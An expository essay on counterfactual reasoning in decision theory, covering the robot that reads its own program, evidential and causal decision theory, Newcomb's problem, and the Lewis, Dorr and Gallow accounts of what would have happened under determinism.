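# Counterfactual consistency for an agent viewed from outside

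## Why choosing needs alternatives when the world has only one history

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among its options. In nearly every version, the agent works out what would follow from each option and takes the one with the best result. The option it takes is the realised action. The others are its unchosen actions, and a claim about where one of them would have led is a counterfactual, a claim about what would be the case if something false were true. The problem of counterfactual consistency arises when an observer knows enough about the agent, either from the past and the laws of physics or from the agent's program, to work out that it could only have acted as it did. If she then supposes that the agent took an unchosen action, her supposition contradicts what she knows, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction.

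Jessica Taylor, who writes on decision theory, puts the problem in terms of a robot. The robot studies physics, discovers that it is a robot and reads its own source code, a program named A. It also believes that it can take either of two actions, X or Y. It takes X. Later it simulates A, feeds in everything it had observed up to the moment of choice, and gets X, as one would expect. But the robot would like to stand by its earlier belief that it could have taken Y. If it could have, then in some possible world with the same laws of physics it does, and in that world A returns Y on those very observations. What a program returns on a given input is a matter of calculation, though, just as the sum of two numbers is. No consistent world contains a correct run of A that ends in Y. (Taylor has proposed two ways out: to treat Y as open only relative to what the robot did not yet know, or to say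 that a robot that took Y would have had a different program.)

The robot considers Y from two standpoints. While it is deciding, it does not know what A returns. Even if it has a complete printout of A, nothing it knows excludes Y until it has worked through the calculation. It asks "what happens if I do Y?" in order to choose, and the answer is a first-person counterfactual, one that an agent uses in deciding whether to take an action. After the simulation, the robot is in the same position as any outsider who has run a copy of A. It now asks "what would have happened if it had done Y?" to judge whether X was a good choice, and the answer is a third-person counterfactual. Not knowing its own output may be enough to keep the deciding robot from contradiction, but the observer already knows that output and so cannot avoid contradiction in this way.

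Philosophers disagree about whether an agent can deliberate about an act and predict it at the same time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Isaac Levi held that deliberation crowds out prediction, so an agent who is still deliberating has no degrees of belief about what she will do. James Joyce replied that she may sensibly assign probabilities to her own acts, and that if she regards herself as free, she need not fit them to the evidence she had beforehand. If Levi is right, an agent who is still deliberating never faces the observer's difficulty, but on Joyce's view she might.

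### The material conditional

The simplest reading of "if" is the material conditional, on which "if p then q" means "not both p and not-q". This makes the conditional true whenever p is false. Logicians call it vacuously true when p being false is the only reason it is true.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman used a piece of butter to show why this reading fails for counterfactuals. Somebody ate the butter yesterday, and nobody had ever heated it. On the material reading, "if that butter had reached 150°F, it would have melted" and "if that butter had reached 150°F, it would not have melted" are both true, because their shared first part is false. Goodman saw the task as specifying when one of these holds and the other does not. Anna Salamon's post *Decision theory* connects the butter example to the design of artificial agents, because an agent that weighs its options has to calculate what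 "would" follow from actions it is not going to take.

In the talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, Gary Drescher (2009) described an agent in a simulated world. The agent can move right to some fruit or left off a cliff, and it moves right. Suppose, for illustration, that the fruit is worth 10 to it and the fall −100. An observer who knows that the agent moved right assigns the following truth values.

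| Material conditional | First part | Whole conditional |
|---|---|---|
| If it moves right, it gets the fruit | true | true |
| If it moves right, it falls | true | false |
| If it moves left, it falls | false | true |
| If it moves left, it gets the fruit | false | true |

The rows for moving right distinguish the good outcome from the bad one, but the rows for moving left do not. The observer is equally justified in scoring a move left at −100 or at 10. She can also score it at a million, because "if it moves left, it gets a hundred thousand pieces of fruit" is also true, and moving right then looks like a serious mistake.

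The material conditional works better for the agent itself, before it has decided. The agent can infer "if I move left, I fall" from the position of the cliff, without assuming which way it will go, so the conditional is informative. This holds only while the agent is unsure of its own action. Once it is certain that it will not move left, it can infer any conditional that begins "if I move left", regardless of where the cliff is.

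### Drescher's argument

The simulated world is a deterministic program, so its starting state and rules fix the whole world history, the complete sequence of events from first to last. The agent was always going to get the fruit, but that does not mean its deliberation about cliffs was pointless.

Drescher replies that "inalterability does not imply futility", because the agent's thinking is itself part of the history and produces the move. The agent moves to the right because a process inside it considers both moves, assigns a value to what would follow from each and selects the better one. He calls that process choice and treats it as a kind of computation. Adding up a list of numbers is also a computation, and it still occurs even though the total could not have been different. Without the adding, there would be no total. An agent that runs a choice process, and is right about what would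 follow from its options, does better than one that acts at random or a fatalist who sees no point in doing anything in particular because nothing can alter what will happen. A designer who wanted successful agents would therefore build ones that choose, and Drescher expects that evolution in a large enough simulated world would favour them too.

The argument holds up well, partly because it relies so little on counterfactuals. One can check that choosers outperform fatalists by writing both programs, running them in the same surroundings and comparing the scores from two runs that actually happen. This kind of experiment cannot show what the chooser would have scored by moving left, because the chooser moves right every time it is run, and running a program that moves left only shows how a different program scores.

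The agent avoids the cliff because it correctly judges that "if I moved left, I would fall." Something has to make that claim true and "if I moved left, I would get the fruit" false, even though the agent never moves left and in its world never could. Drescher calls this missing link the "would be-if" relation. He mentions formal accounts of it by the philosopher David Lewis and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, but doubts that either is necessarily the right one for making choices. He acknowledges that a fully convincing case would need a theory he has not presented.

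One response to this problem is to explain what an agent *can* do. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, grants that, in one sense of "can", determinism leaves us able to do only what we actually do, but sets that sense aside as irrelevant to decision theory. A person who falls out of a helicopter will hit the ground whatever she wants, whereas a hiker at a junction will go left or right depending on her beliefs and desires. Roughly, Schwarz's definition is that an agent can do something if some available decision would bring it about, where a decision is available if some possible variation in her beliefs and desires would lead to it. This correctly distinguishes the hiker from the faller without any exception to determinism. But the definition itself uses "would" twice, so it identifies the agent's options without explaining what makes a claim about an unchosen option true.

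### Evidential and causal decision theory

The two standard theories of choice differ over this "would". Both score an option $a$ by its expected utility, the average of the utilities $U(o_i)$ of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each outcome is on the supposition that the agent takes $a$. But they use different supposition functions. A supposition function is the rule that turns the agent's probabilities $P$ into the probabilities she uses when she supposes an option taken.

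Evidential decision theory (EDT) judges an action by the outcome to be expected given that one takes it. Its supposition function is ordinary conditional probability:

$$EU_e(a)=\sum_i U(o_i)\,P(o_i\mid a),\qquad P(o_i\mid a)=\frac{P(o_i\wedge a)}{P(a)}$$

Causal decision theory (CDT) judges an action by what it would bring about, holding fixed what it does not influence:

$$EU_c(a)=\sum_i U(o_i)\,P(o_i\,/\!/\,a)$$

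The double stroke, a notation from Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, stands for supposing $a$ in the subjunctive. Schwarz illustrates this with the hypothesis that Nazi Germany had nuclear weapons in 1944. If we learned that it did, we would infer that something, perhaps sabotage, stopped Hitler from using them, since we know he didn't. If we instead ask what would have happened if Germany had had them, we conclude that he probably would have used them. In the subjunctive case, we imagine a world that matches the actual one up to the relevant time, departs from it just enough for the event to happen, and then follows the usual laws.

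There are several ways to make that precise. Robert Stalnaker, followed by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, used the probability of the counterfactual "if $a$ were done, this state would obtain". Lewis instead averaged over hypotheses about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on her acts. In the newest version, *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) models the agent's situation as a set of equations, each of which gives the value of one variable in terms of its causes. To suppose an act, one deletes the equation that determines the act and substitutes the supposed act into all the others. If the supposed act is the one the agent performs anyway, every other variable keeps its actual value, a property that statisticians call consistency. Consistency ties the counterfactual for the realised action to the facts, but it doesn't do so for the unchosen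 actions. For those, the method works only because the modeller has deleted the equation that, for an outside observer, determines what the agent does.

EDT also has trouble with this observer, but for a different reason. Its formula divides by $P(a)$, so an option that is certain not to be taken has no evidential expected utility. Probabilities conditional on moving left are therefore undefined, whereas the material conditional made every claim about moving left true. One advantage of CDT here is that it does not need a probability for the act, but it does need a subjunctive supposition that makes sense.

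### Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion

EDT and CDT agree in most everyday cases, where an act is evidence for an outcome because the act helps cause it. The physicist William Newcomb invented a puzzle in which they disagree, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophy in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

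| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) make the predictor right 99% of the time. If utility equals dollars, an evidential decision theorist values one-boxing at 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 and two-boxing at 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000, so she takes one box. Yudkowsky and Soares note an exception when she starts out certain that she will take both, which leads to the division by zero again. A causal decision theorist holds that the contents do not depend on her act. If $q$ is her probability that the million is there, she values one-boxing at $1{,}000{,}000q$ and two-boxing at $1{,}000{,}000q+1{,}000$, so she takes both boxes whatever $q$ is.

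One-boxers point out that they nearly always leave with a million and two-boxers with a thousand. Two-boxers answer that a friend who could see into the opaque box would advise taking both, whatever she saw there. They are not impressed that one-boxers end up richer, because people who fly business class are also richer than people who fly economy, and buying the ticket didn't make them rich. Drescher, who one-boxes, finds the complaint that the game punishes rationality suspect, since the player has heard the rules in advance and can act on them.

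The dispute is partly about third-person counterfactuals. If a predictor is certain to be right, and an agent one-boxes and collects her million, causal decision theorists maintain that she would still have done better by taking both boxes. They imagine a world where she takes both and the million is there anyway, which means the infallible predictor has made a mistake. One-boxers instead imagine a world where she takes both, the prediction was different and the opaque box is empty. Neither side can settle the matter by looking at what happened, because she took only one box.

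The smoking lesion problem reverses the appeal of the two theories. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Brian Skyrms, a lesion of the arteries causes both a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, a fatal lung cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time, and smoking does not cause it. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and avoiding the cancer at $1,000,000. The causal decision theorist smokes because smoking does not change her risk of cancer. The evidential decision theorist abstains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion.

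Schwarz's textbook has a similar case, with a gene in place of the lesion. Smoking adds 1 to utility and cancer takes away 10. If the probability of cancer is 0.8 given smoking and 0.2 given abstaining, EDT scores smoking at −7 and abstaining at −2. For CDT, the probability of cancer is the same number $c$ whether we suppose the agent smokes or abstains, so smoking scores $1-10c$, which is 1 more than the $-10c$ for abstaining. An agent who abstains here seems to give up a pleasure only to stay ignorant of their genes.

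Defenders of EDT reply with the "tickle defence". If the gene works by producing a desire to smoke, an agent who notices the desire already has evidence that she carries the gene. Smoking then gives her no further evidence, so the two conditional probabilities become equal and EDT recommends smoking too. This reply works only if agents know their own desires and choose in accordance with them, and Lewis, among others, objected that not all agents do. Opinions also differ on how good a test case the lesion is. Sjölander uses it as a running example because it seems relatively uncontroversial, while *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) lists it among problems that philosophers consider questionably well-defined. More than fifty years of argument about Newcomb's problem have produced no consensus.

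### Two forms of the conflict

Both theories assign values to actions the agent will not take, and an observer can know enough to make this problematic in two ways.

Let $H$ be a complete description of a deterministic world at some moment long before the agent existed, and let $L$ be the laws of nature. Together, $H$ and $L$ entail that the agent does X, so supposing that it does Y instead requires giving up at least one of them. Drescher illustrates this with his right hand. He defines a property that a state of the universe has if and only if the laws, applied to that state, result in his hand being raised a billion years later. If his hand is up now, the universe had the property a billion years ago. If his hand were down under the same laws, the universe would have lacked it. Drescher accepts this and says that he has as much choice about the ancient property as about his hand, though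 he neither changes nor causes anything in the past. A causal decision theorist cannot easily agree, because she holds fixed whatever her act does not influence.

When the agent is a known program, the conflict arises without any appeal to history. It is a mathematical fact that program A, run on the robot's observations, returns X. A different past is at least logically possible, but a world in which A returns Y on those observations is no more possible than one in which 7 + 5 is 13. On Stalnaker's analysis of counterfactuals, "if p were so, q would be so" is true when q holds in the nearest world in which p holds, and also when p holds in no world. "If A had returned Y, the robot would have prospered" and "if A had returned Y, the robot would have perished" are therefore both vacuously true, as were both material conditionals about the butter.

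## The past, the laws and a different action cannot all be held fixed

Schwarz begins his 2014 post *Decision-making under determinism* with a choice between raising an arm and lowering it. Suppose an agent in a café makes this choice at noon. A raised arm would bring the waiter over, but she lowers hers. As before, $H$ is the state of the world long before she was born and $L$ is the deterministic laws of nature. An observer who wants to judge her choice asks what would have happened if she had raised her arm, keeping in place everything that her choice does not influence. This leads to a contradiction:

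1. $H$ is true, and her choice has no influence on whether it is true.
2. $L$ is true, and her choice has no influence on that either.
3. So if she had raised her arm, $H$ and $L$ would both still have been true.
4. $H$ and $L$ together entail that she lowers her arm.
5. Whatever follows from things that would have been true would also have been true. So if she had raised her arm, she would have lowered it.
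6. But if she had raised her arm, she would not have lowered it.

In *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, Dorr (2016) gives a stricter version of this argument, about blinking, and considers which step to reject. He thinks we cannot accept the result and say that in a deterministic world nothing would have been different whatever anyone had done, because we reason well about deterministic worlds that contain only inanimate things. Given a description of some dominoes and a bell, for example, we can work out which dominoes would ring the bell if they fell. He also finds step 5 hard to reject, since it needs only two premises, $H$ and $L$, and a supposition that is possible in itself, such as a raised arm. The remaining candidates for rejection are the claims about the past and the laws in step 3.

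On one reading of "if", the past obviously would have been different if the person had acted differently. Someone at a tenth-floor window above concrete can truly say "if I had jumped, I would have been killed". Since she has no wish to die, she can also say "if I had jumped, it would have been because somebody had put up a safety net". The second remark is a backtracking counterfactual, one on which the past would have been different if the present were. The two remarks cannot both be true on the same reading, so "if" must mean something different in each. A person deciding whether to jump should use the reading on which she dies, and steps 1 to 3 are hard to resist on that reading.

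Schwarz's diagnosis is that the facts outside an agent's control are not closed under logical consequence. In other words, something can follow from facts she does not control and still be under her control. Dorr discusses a simple example. Cecil never tosses a certain fair coin, so it never lands heads and it never lands tails. He could not have made it land heads, and he could not have made it land tails. But he could have tossed it, and then one of those two facts would have been false. (This assumes that there is no fact about how an untossed coin would have landed, which some philosophers dispute.)

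The diagnosis explains how the agent can have influence over her arm but not over $H$ or $L$. It does not describe the history in which she raises her arm. Just as Cecil's coin lands one way or the other in every world where he tosses it, at least one of $H$ and $L$ is false in every world where the agent raises her arm.

### Lewis keeps the past

On David Lewis's account, if the agent had raised her arm, the world would have been exactly as it was until moments before noon. Then something that $L$ rules out would have happened, probably inside her head, such as a few extra neurons firing. From then on events would have followed $L$ again, so her arm would have gone up and the waiter would have come. Lewis called the exception a small miracle, meaning only that it violates a law of the actual world.

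The miracle has to come slightly before the action. If history were unchanged right up to noon, an arm that was down an instant earlier would have to jump into the air. Dorr imagines a man who was in his kitchen until after noon. If the man had started driving at noon and the whole earlier past had stayed the same, he would have teleported into the car and then probably crashed from surprise. To avoid such jumps, Lewis allowed for a short transition, which the philosopher Jonathan Bennett called a ramp. Even on Lewis's account, then, the last few moments before the act would have been different.

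The drawback of Lewis's account is that $L$ would have been false if the agent had acted differently. Dorr illustrates this with Frank, a philosopher of physics who has spent his career defending $L$, which is in fact true. Frank is debating Nancy, who believes that $L$ has exceptions. Nobody has put a glass of water on his lectern, but if somebody had, then on Lewis's account $L$ would have been false and Frank would have spent his career on a mistake. The same would be true if Frank had raised his arm when he actually lowered it.

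This gives Frank a strange protection against regret. Whenever he does something foolish, he can reflect that if he had been more sensible, his life's work would have been worthless. If Frank convinces Nancy that $L$ is true, she is worse off than he is. She badly wants not to have wasted her career, and she chooses by asking what would happen if she took each option. Whichever option she expects to take, she believes that any other would have made her right about $L$. So an option looks worse as soon as she leans towards it, and she can never settle on one.

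Lewis denied that an agent who acted differently would have caused the miracle. That protects him from the charge of giving people power over the laws of physics, but it does not help with Frank, whose reason for not regretting his mistakes depends on what would have been the case, whether or not he would have caused it.

### Dorr keeps the laws

Dorr prefers to give up $H$. In his view, if the agent had raised her arm, $L$ would have been true without exception, and the world would have been different at every earlier time. But until shortly before noon, the differences would have been microscopic. There would still have been a café and a waiter, and nearly everything historians believe would still have been true.

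Lewis had considered this possibility and doubted that it would work. In a world like ours, small differences soon grow into large ones, so he could not see how two deterministic worlds could stay only slightly different for long. If he was right, a world that obeyed $L$ and contained the raised arm might have had a very different past.

Dorr replies with a mathematical fact about the kind of deterministic theory that physicists have proposed. Such a theory has a space of possible states and a rule $\Phi$, where $\Phi(x,s)$ is the state of the world $x$ seconds after it is in state $s$. The rule is continuous, which means that sufficiently small changes to $x$ and $s$ make only a small change to the result. Let $d$ be a continuous measure of the distance between two states. Then for every initial state $s$, every finite length of time $T$ and every $\varepsilon>0$, there is a neighbourhood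 $O$ of $s$ such that

$$d\big(\Phi(x,s'),\,\Phi(x,s)\big)<\varepsilon\qquad\text{for all } s'\in O \text{ and } 0\le x\le T.$$

So if the past is finite, some other starting state keeps the world as close as we like to its actual history throughout that past.

If the claim were false, there would be initial states $s_1,s_2,\dots$ converging to $s$, and times $x_1,x_2,\dots$ in $[0,T]$, such that $\Phi(x_n,s_n)$ and $\Phi(x_n,s)$ were at least $\varepsilon$ apart for every $n$. Because $[0,T]$ is closed and bounded, some subsequence of the times converges to a time $y$ in it. By continuity, both $\Phi(x_n,s_n)$ and $\Phi(x_n,s)$ converge to $\Phi(y,s)$ along that subsequence. The distance between them therefore shrinks to zero, which contradicts their being at least $\varepsilon$ apart.

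This result holds even if differences between worlds grow rapidly. If every difference grows tenfold each second, a world that starts $\varepsilon/10^{T}$ away from ours is only $\varepsilon$ away after $T$ seconds.

That shows that worlds obeying $L$ can follow ours closely until noon, but perhaps the agent lowers her arm in all of them. The growth of small differences helps Dorr here, because it lets worlds with almost indistinguishable pasts have very different futures. In the tenfold example, a world $\varepsilon$ away from ours at one moment is a million times further away six seconds later. Scientists successfully model the firing of neurons as a chancy process, and Dorr infers that any medically possible pattern of firing, including those that raise an arm, occurs in some world that obeys $L$ and approximately matches ours until a few seconds before.

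This part of the reply is less secure than the theorem. It relies on what Dorr calls the Independence Conjecture, which is roughly that once we know the world's present large-scale state, knowing its large-scale past gives us almost no further information about its large-scale future. He thinks the success of statistical mechanics supports the conjecture, but he does not expect a proof soon, even for a toy system.

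Moving an arm is also an easy case. Dorr considers what would have happened if a big comet had hit Washington yesterday afternoon. The comet would have had to spend weeks or perhaps years on a different path, and astronomers would presumably have noticed it. Someone who keeps $L$ must either accept that there would have been an evacuation or suppose that a series of freak events hid the comet.

The main difficulty with Dorr's view is its implication that if the agent had raised her arm, the state of the world billions of years ago would have been different. That sounds like backward causation. Dorr answers that one thing can depend counterfactually on another without being its effect, and that Lewis needs to agree because of his ramp. This principle leads Dorr to some odd conclusions. If the universe began perfectly mirror-symmetric and $L$ preserves the symmetry, there is a second agent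 in a mirror-image café. Dorr is inclined to say that if the first agent had raised her arm, the second would have too, even though neither influences the other.

Dorr defends giving up the past rather than the laws by trying to construct a counterpart to Frank. This counterpart, Lavinia, has devoted her career to the claim that the first million years of history, together with $L$, entail that there is no glass of water on her lectern during a particular debate. If somebody had put one there, her career would have been a mistake. Dorr finds this much easier to accept than the corresponding conclusion about Frank, since Lavinia chose to stake her career on that very lectern. Nobody could devote a career to her claim written in the language of physics, because it would include an enormous number of quantities, each to an absurd number of decimal places, whereas the laws are probably simple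 enough for someone to believe.

The comparison makes Lewis's view look harder to accept than Dorr's, but it depends on which propositions people can grasp. The agent's arm has no more influence on complicated facts about the early universe than on simple ones. On either view, a causal decision theorist cannot hold fixed everything her act does not influence. Dorr, who defends a form of causal decision theory, accepts that what we do not influence may still depend counterfactually on what we do.

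There may also be no single answer. Dorr notes that "a miracle would have to have occurred" and "the past would have to have been different all the way back" both sound obviously true when somebody raises the question. He attributes both impressions to unusual contexts. Holguín and Teitel, in *On the plurality of counterfactuals*, argue that the whole dispute about miracles ignores how far counterfactuals depend on context, and they extend their discussion to theories of rational choice. Even if they are right, a decision theory that uses counterfactuals still has to specify which ones.

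### Gallow keeps each, but not both together

Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, wants to avoid both costs. He sets out four claims, each of them plausible, which cannot all be true in a deterministic world. Applied to the arm, they are:

| If she had raised her arm, ... | Lewis | Dorr | Gallow |
|---|---|---|---|
| there would not have been a miracle | rejects | accepts | accepts |
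| the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| something that is true would have been false | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| anything that follows from two things that would have been true would also have been true | accepts | accepts | rejects |

Every truth follows from the initial conditions together with the absence of miracles. If both would have been the same, and the claim in the last row is correct, then every truth would still have been true. Nothing would then have been different, which contradicts the third row. Gallow gives up the claim in the last row, which philosophers call agglomeration. It corresponds to step 5 of the argument about the café.

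He wants the first two claims because rejecting either leads causal decision theory to recommend what look like foolish bets on the laws or the past.

Gallow starts from causal influence. Like Sjölander, he represents influence with a set of equations and supposes an act by setting its variable directly. A counterfactual is true if it holds in some correct model. A correct model meets three conditions. Its variables must be distinct, which requires at least that every combination of their values is possible. (Otherwise playing poker would count as a cause of playing cards.) Each equation must still hold when one varies the causes in it, in all worlds not too different from ours. And the model must include every influence that one of its variables has on another.

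Let $A$ be 1 if the agent raises her arm and 0 if she lowers it, and let $M$ be 1 if there is a miracle and 0 otherwise. Gallow's models also include the winnings from a bet, but Schwarz (2023) points out in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* that $A$ and $M$ are enough. Both are actually 0, and no equation connects them. If we set $A$ to 1, $M$ stays at 0, so there would not have been a miracle. Now let $C$ be 1 if the initial conditions are as they actually were. In a model containing only $A$ and $C$, setting $A$ to 1 leaves $C$ at 1, so the initial conditions would have been the same.

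To ask about the laws and the initial conditions together, we would need a model with $A$, $M$ and $C$. But if $M=0$ and $C=1$, then $A$ has to be 0 (her arm is not raised), so the variables are not distinct and there is no correct model. Gallow's semantics therefore does not evaluate the claim that both would have been the same if she had raised her arm, or the claim that at least one would have been different. He is not sure how to extend the theory to such claims, or whether anyone should.

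$A$ does not influence $M$ on either Lewis's or Dorr's account. On Lewis's account, every nearby world where she raises her arm contains a miracle, which seems to support the equation $M:=A$. But that equation also requires every nearby world where she lowers her arm to be free of miracles. Gallow says that the actual world is only one of the nearby worlds where she lowers her arm. In others, something else is slightly different, and on Lewis's account the difference comes from a miracle. So $M$ is sometimes 0 and sometimes 1 when her arm is down, and it cannot be a function of $A$. In Dorr's nearby worlds, $M$ is always 0, so again $A$ makes no difference to it. Parallel reasoning shows that $A$ does not influence $C$.

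This relies on the unusual assumption that even when something is already true, worlds other than the actual one can be relevant to what would happen if it were true. Many theories consider only the actual world in such cases. Gallow argues that this rule gives bad results for causation. If Jesus had not been born, the Defenestration of Prague in 1618 would not have happened. If the actual world were the only relevant world in which he was born, his birth would automatically count as determining the defenestration. Gallow thinks it did not, because Jesus could easily have been born in a slightly different way, and history would then have taken another course.

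### Schwarz's objections

Schwarz raises eleven objections, and Gallow answers them in the comments under the post. Several concern the formal apparatus. Schwarz says that if nearby worlds are similar worlds, then the actual world is surely more similar to itself than any world with a miracle, so he sees no independent reason for the assumption about Jesus. He also doubts that $M$ belongs in a causal model, where one expects variables for local matters, such as whether somebody released a brake. Gallow replies that $M$ describes only whether events in some region just before the choice obey the laws. That makes it local, but Schwarz responds that the original question was about any violation anywhere.

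A further difficulty is that setting a variable directly leaves out any ramp, meaning the earlier changes that would lead up to the new value. In an example from Bennett, a dam bursts and sweeps away several cars on a valley road. If there had been no cars on the road at that moment, there would have been no inquiry into their mysterious disappearance, because they would never have driven onto the road. But in a model that sets the number of cars to zero and keeps the fact that they drove on earlier, the inquiry takes place. Gallow suggests that variables carry presuppositions which rule out such models, but Schwarz does not see how that helps.

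The cleverest objection relies on a looser description of the laws. Suppose the laws contain a constant whose value is 1 but could have been 0. Let $F$ be 1 if laws of this form hold without violation, whatever the value of the constant. Suppose that raising her arm would be a bet that a certain atrocity never happened. Suppose too that if the constant were 0, the actual initial conditions would lead to a history in which the atrocity never happened and she raised her arm. Since $F$ leaves the constant open, every combination of $A$, $F$ and $C$ is possible, and the three can appear in one model. But whenever all three are 1, the constant must be 0, and she wins the bet. The equation for winning, $W:=A\cdot F\cdot C$, seems to meet Gallow's conditions. Since $F$ and $C$ are actually 1, setting $A$ to 1 gives $W=1$. So in this model, if she had bet that the atrocity never happened, it would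 never have happened.

Gallow eventually answers that his earlier work left out a condition. An equation must also remain correct in the worlds one reaches by changing its variables, and the equation in this example does not. Schwarz agrees that this blocks the example but finds the condition strange, because a world with a miracle may well have a different causal structure from ours.

I think the most serious objection concerns combining models. If one correct model covers the arm and the laws, and another covers the arm and the initial conditions, we would expect a larger model to cover all three. Gallow grants that current methods cannot provide one and calls the search for better methods worthwhile. Schwarz replies that finding one would defeat Gallow's proposal, because raising the arm in that model would have to produce a miracle, different initial conditions or an impossible combination.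 The proposal was supposed to avoid all of these results, and it does so only as long as nobody finds the larger model.

Schwarz illustrates the gap with two deals. One pays the agent \$1 if there is no miracle and costs her \$1 if there is. The other pays her \$1 if the initial conditions are as they were and costs her \$1 if they are not. On Gallow's theory, she should accept each. A merged deal pays her \$2 if both conditions hold, nothing if only one does, and costs her \$2 if neither does. (These figures correct those in the post, which do not quite add up.) The merged deal has the same total payoff as the two separate deals in every case, but the theory has no model for it.

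Gallow is undecided about this objection, but he replies that two bets can each be reasonable when a bet on both results is not. Suppose that taking a bet means tossing a coin. It can be reasonable to pay 50 cents for a bet that pays \$1 if the coin does not land heads, or for one that pays \$1 if it does not land tails, but nobody should pay for a bet that it will land neither way. However, the bet on neither is not the sum of the other two, which together always pay \$1. The merged deal is the sum of its parts, so the coin example does not explain why it should be harder to evaluate than they are.

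### Giving a value to an impossible combination

The 2014 post had already discussed ways to evaluate raising the arm without describing a whole world in which it is raised. One comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, whose decision theory treats an option as a function from states of the world to outcomes. If "$H$ and $L$ are true" is a state, the function for raising the arm can assign it the outcome "the waiter comes", without requiring a possible world in which $H$, $L$ and the raised arm occur together. But Schwarz asks what makes this the right function, given that the state entails that the arm goes down.

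Brian Skyrms's version of causal decision theory gives a similar result with chances:

$$EU(a)=\sum_K P(K)\sum_i \mathrm{Ch}_K(o_i\mid a)\,U(o_i)$$

Here each $K$ is a hypothesis about the chances, and $\mathrm{Ch}_K(o_i\mid a)$ is the chance of an outcome given the act if $K$ is true. If $K$ is the hypothesis that $H$ and $L$ hold, the chance of a raised arm is zero, so we cannot calculate the conditional chance by dividing by it. Schwarz suggests taking conditional chances as basic instead. We could then say that the waiter is certain to come given a raised arm, because that is how waiters respond to raised arms.

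If $H$, $L$ and the raised arm are all true in that outcome, it is contradictory, and Schwarz does not know how to assign it a value. Standard logic offers little help, because on the orthodox view, which Williamson defends in *Counterpossibles*, every counterpossible (a counterfactual whose first part is impossible) is true, or at least not false. So, as with the robot's program, "the waiter would have come" is no better than "the waiter would have stayed away". Williamson attributes the impression that some counterpossibles are false to a fallible habit of thought. Others take the impression seriously. Dorr observes that if we suppose he is a poached egg, which is arguably impossible, it would be odd to conclude that he would then be a normal human being. Even someone who rejects the orthodox view still needs a way to work out how good a contradictory outcome is.

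The alternative is to leave the outcome incomplete and count only what the agent cares about. This works if she cares only about the waiter. But suppose the waiter is worth 1 to her, and the truth of $L$ and the truth of $H$ are worth 10 each. Lowering her arm gives her 20. If we check each item separately, as in Gallow's models, and add the results, raising it would have given her 21. This seems reasonable, since caring about physics shouldn't stop her from getting coffee. But in every possible world where she raises her arm, $H$ or $L$ is false, so she gets at most 11.

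Adding also works only when the items have separate values. If she wants $H$ and $L$ to be true together and does not care about either alone, there are no separate values to add, and the incomplete outcome does not specify whether both are true, which is the one thing she wants to know.

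## Bets on the laws and on the past

Arif Ahmed argued in *Causal Decision Theory: A Counterexample* (2013) that causal decision theory can lead someone who is confident of a deterministic theory to bet against it. He argued in *Causal Decision Theory and the Fixity of the Past* (2014) that it can also lead such a person to take a bet about the distant past that she is sure to lose. Both arguments rely on the fact that, under determinism, a person could not have acted differently given the same past and the same laws. Elga simplified the bets in *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (2021) and proved that no decision theory in a very wide class gives the answers that causal decision theorists want for both.

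### Betting on the laws

Let $D$ be the proposition that certain deterministic laws, such as those of Newtonian mechanics, hold without exception. The agent's evidence favours $D$, so her probability for it is above 1/2. She can endorse $D$ by raising her hand or deny it by leaving her hand down. She is certain that her choice has no causal influence on $D$ or on the distant past. She cares only about endorsing a truth or denying a falsehood.

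| | $D$ true | $D$ false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise her hand (endorse $D$) | 1 | 0 |
| Leave it down (deny $D$) | 0 | 1 |

Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, make the agent a scientist who has written a paper full of arguments and experiments in favour of some deterministic laws. She only has to add the conclusion. It seems obvious that she should endorse $D$, since it would be very odd to conclude that the laws are false.

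Suppose her probability for $D$ is 0.9. On an account like Lewis's, which holds the past fixed and allows a small miracle, if $D$ is true, it would have been false had she acted differently. Let $p$ be her probability that $D$ is true and she raises her hand. Her probability that $D$ is true and she keeps her hand down is then $0.9-p$. Assume that if $D$ is false, it would have been false whatever she did.

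| What is in fact the case | Probability | If she endorsed $D$ | If she denied $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $D$ is true and she raises her hand | $p$ | right | right |
| $D$ is true and she leaves it down | $0.9-p$ | wrong | wrong |
| $D$ is false | 0.1 | wrong | right |

In the top row she endorses a true theory. But if she had denied it, the theory would have been false, so she would have been right then too. In the middle row she denies a true theory, and endorsing it would have made no difference to her score because it would then have been false. Adding up the cases in which she is right gives

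$$U(\text{endorse})=p,\qquad U(\text{deny})=p+0.1.$$

Denying $D$ wins by 0.1, whatever the value of $p$. If $p$ is 0.45, denying $D$ scores 0.55 against 0.45. If $p$ is 0.9, so that she is certain to raise her hand if $D$ is true, it scores 1 against 0.9. More evidence for $D$ doesn't reverse the result. Even if $D$ has a probability of 0.999, denying it wins by 0.001.

The assumption about worlds where $D$ is false keeps the arithmetic simple, but Williamson and Sandgren show that the argument works without it. Whenever endorsing $D$ would be right, denying it would be right too. We have already seen this for an agent who correctly endorses $D$. Suppose instead that an agent denies $D$ but would have been right to endorse it. If she had endorsed it, the past would have been the same, and that past together with $D$ would have led her to raise her hand. Since she has that same past and has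 not raised her hand, $D$ must actually be false, and her denial is right. So denying $D$ never does worse than endorsing it. McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, adds that denying $D$ does strictly better if she gives any credence to $D$ being false whatever she does.

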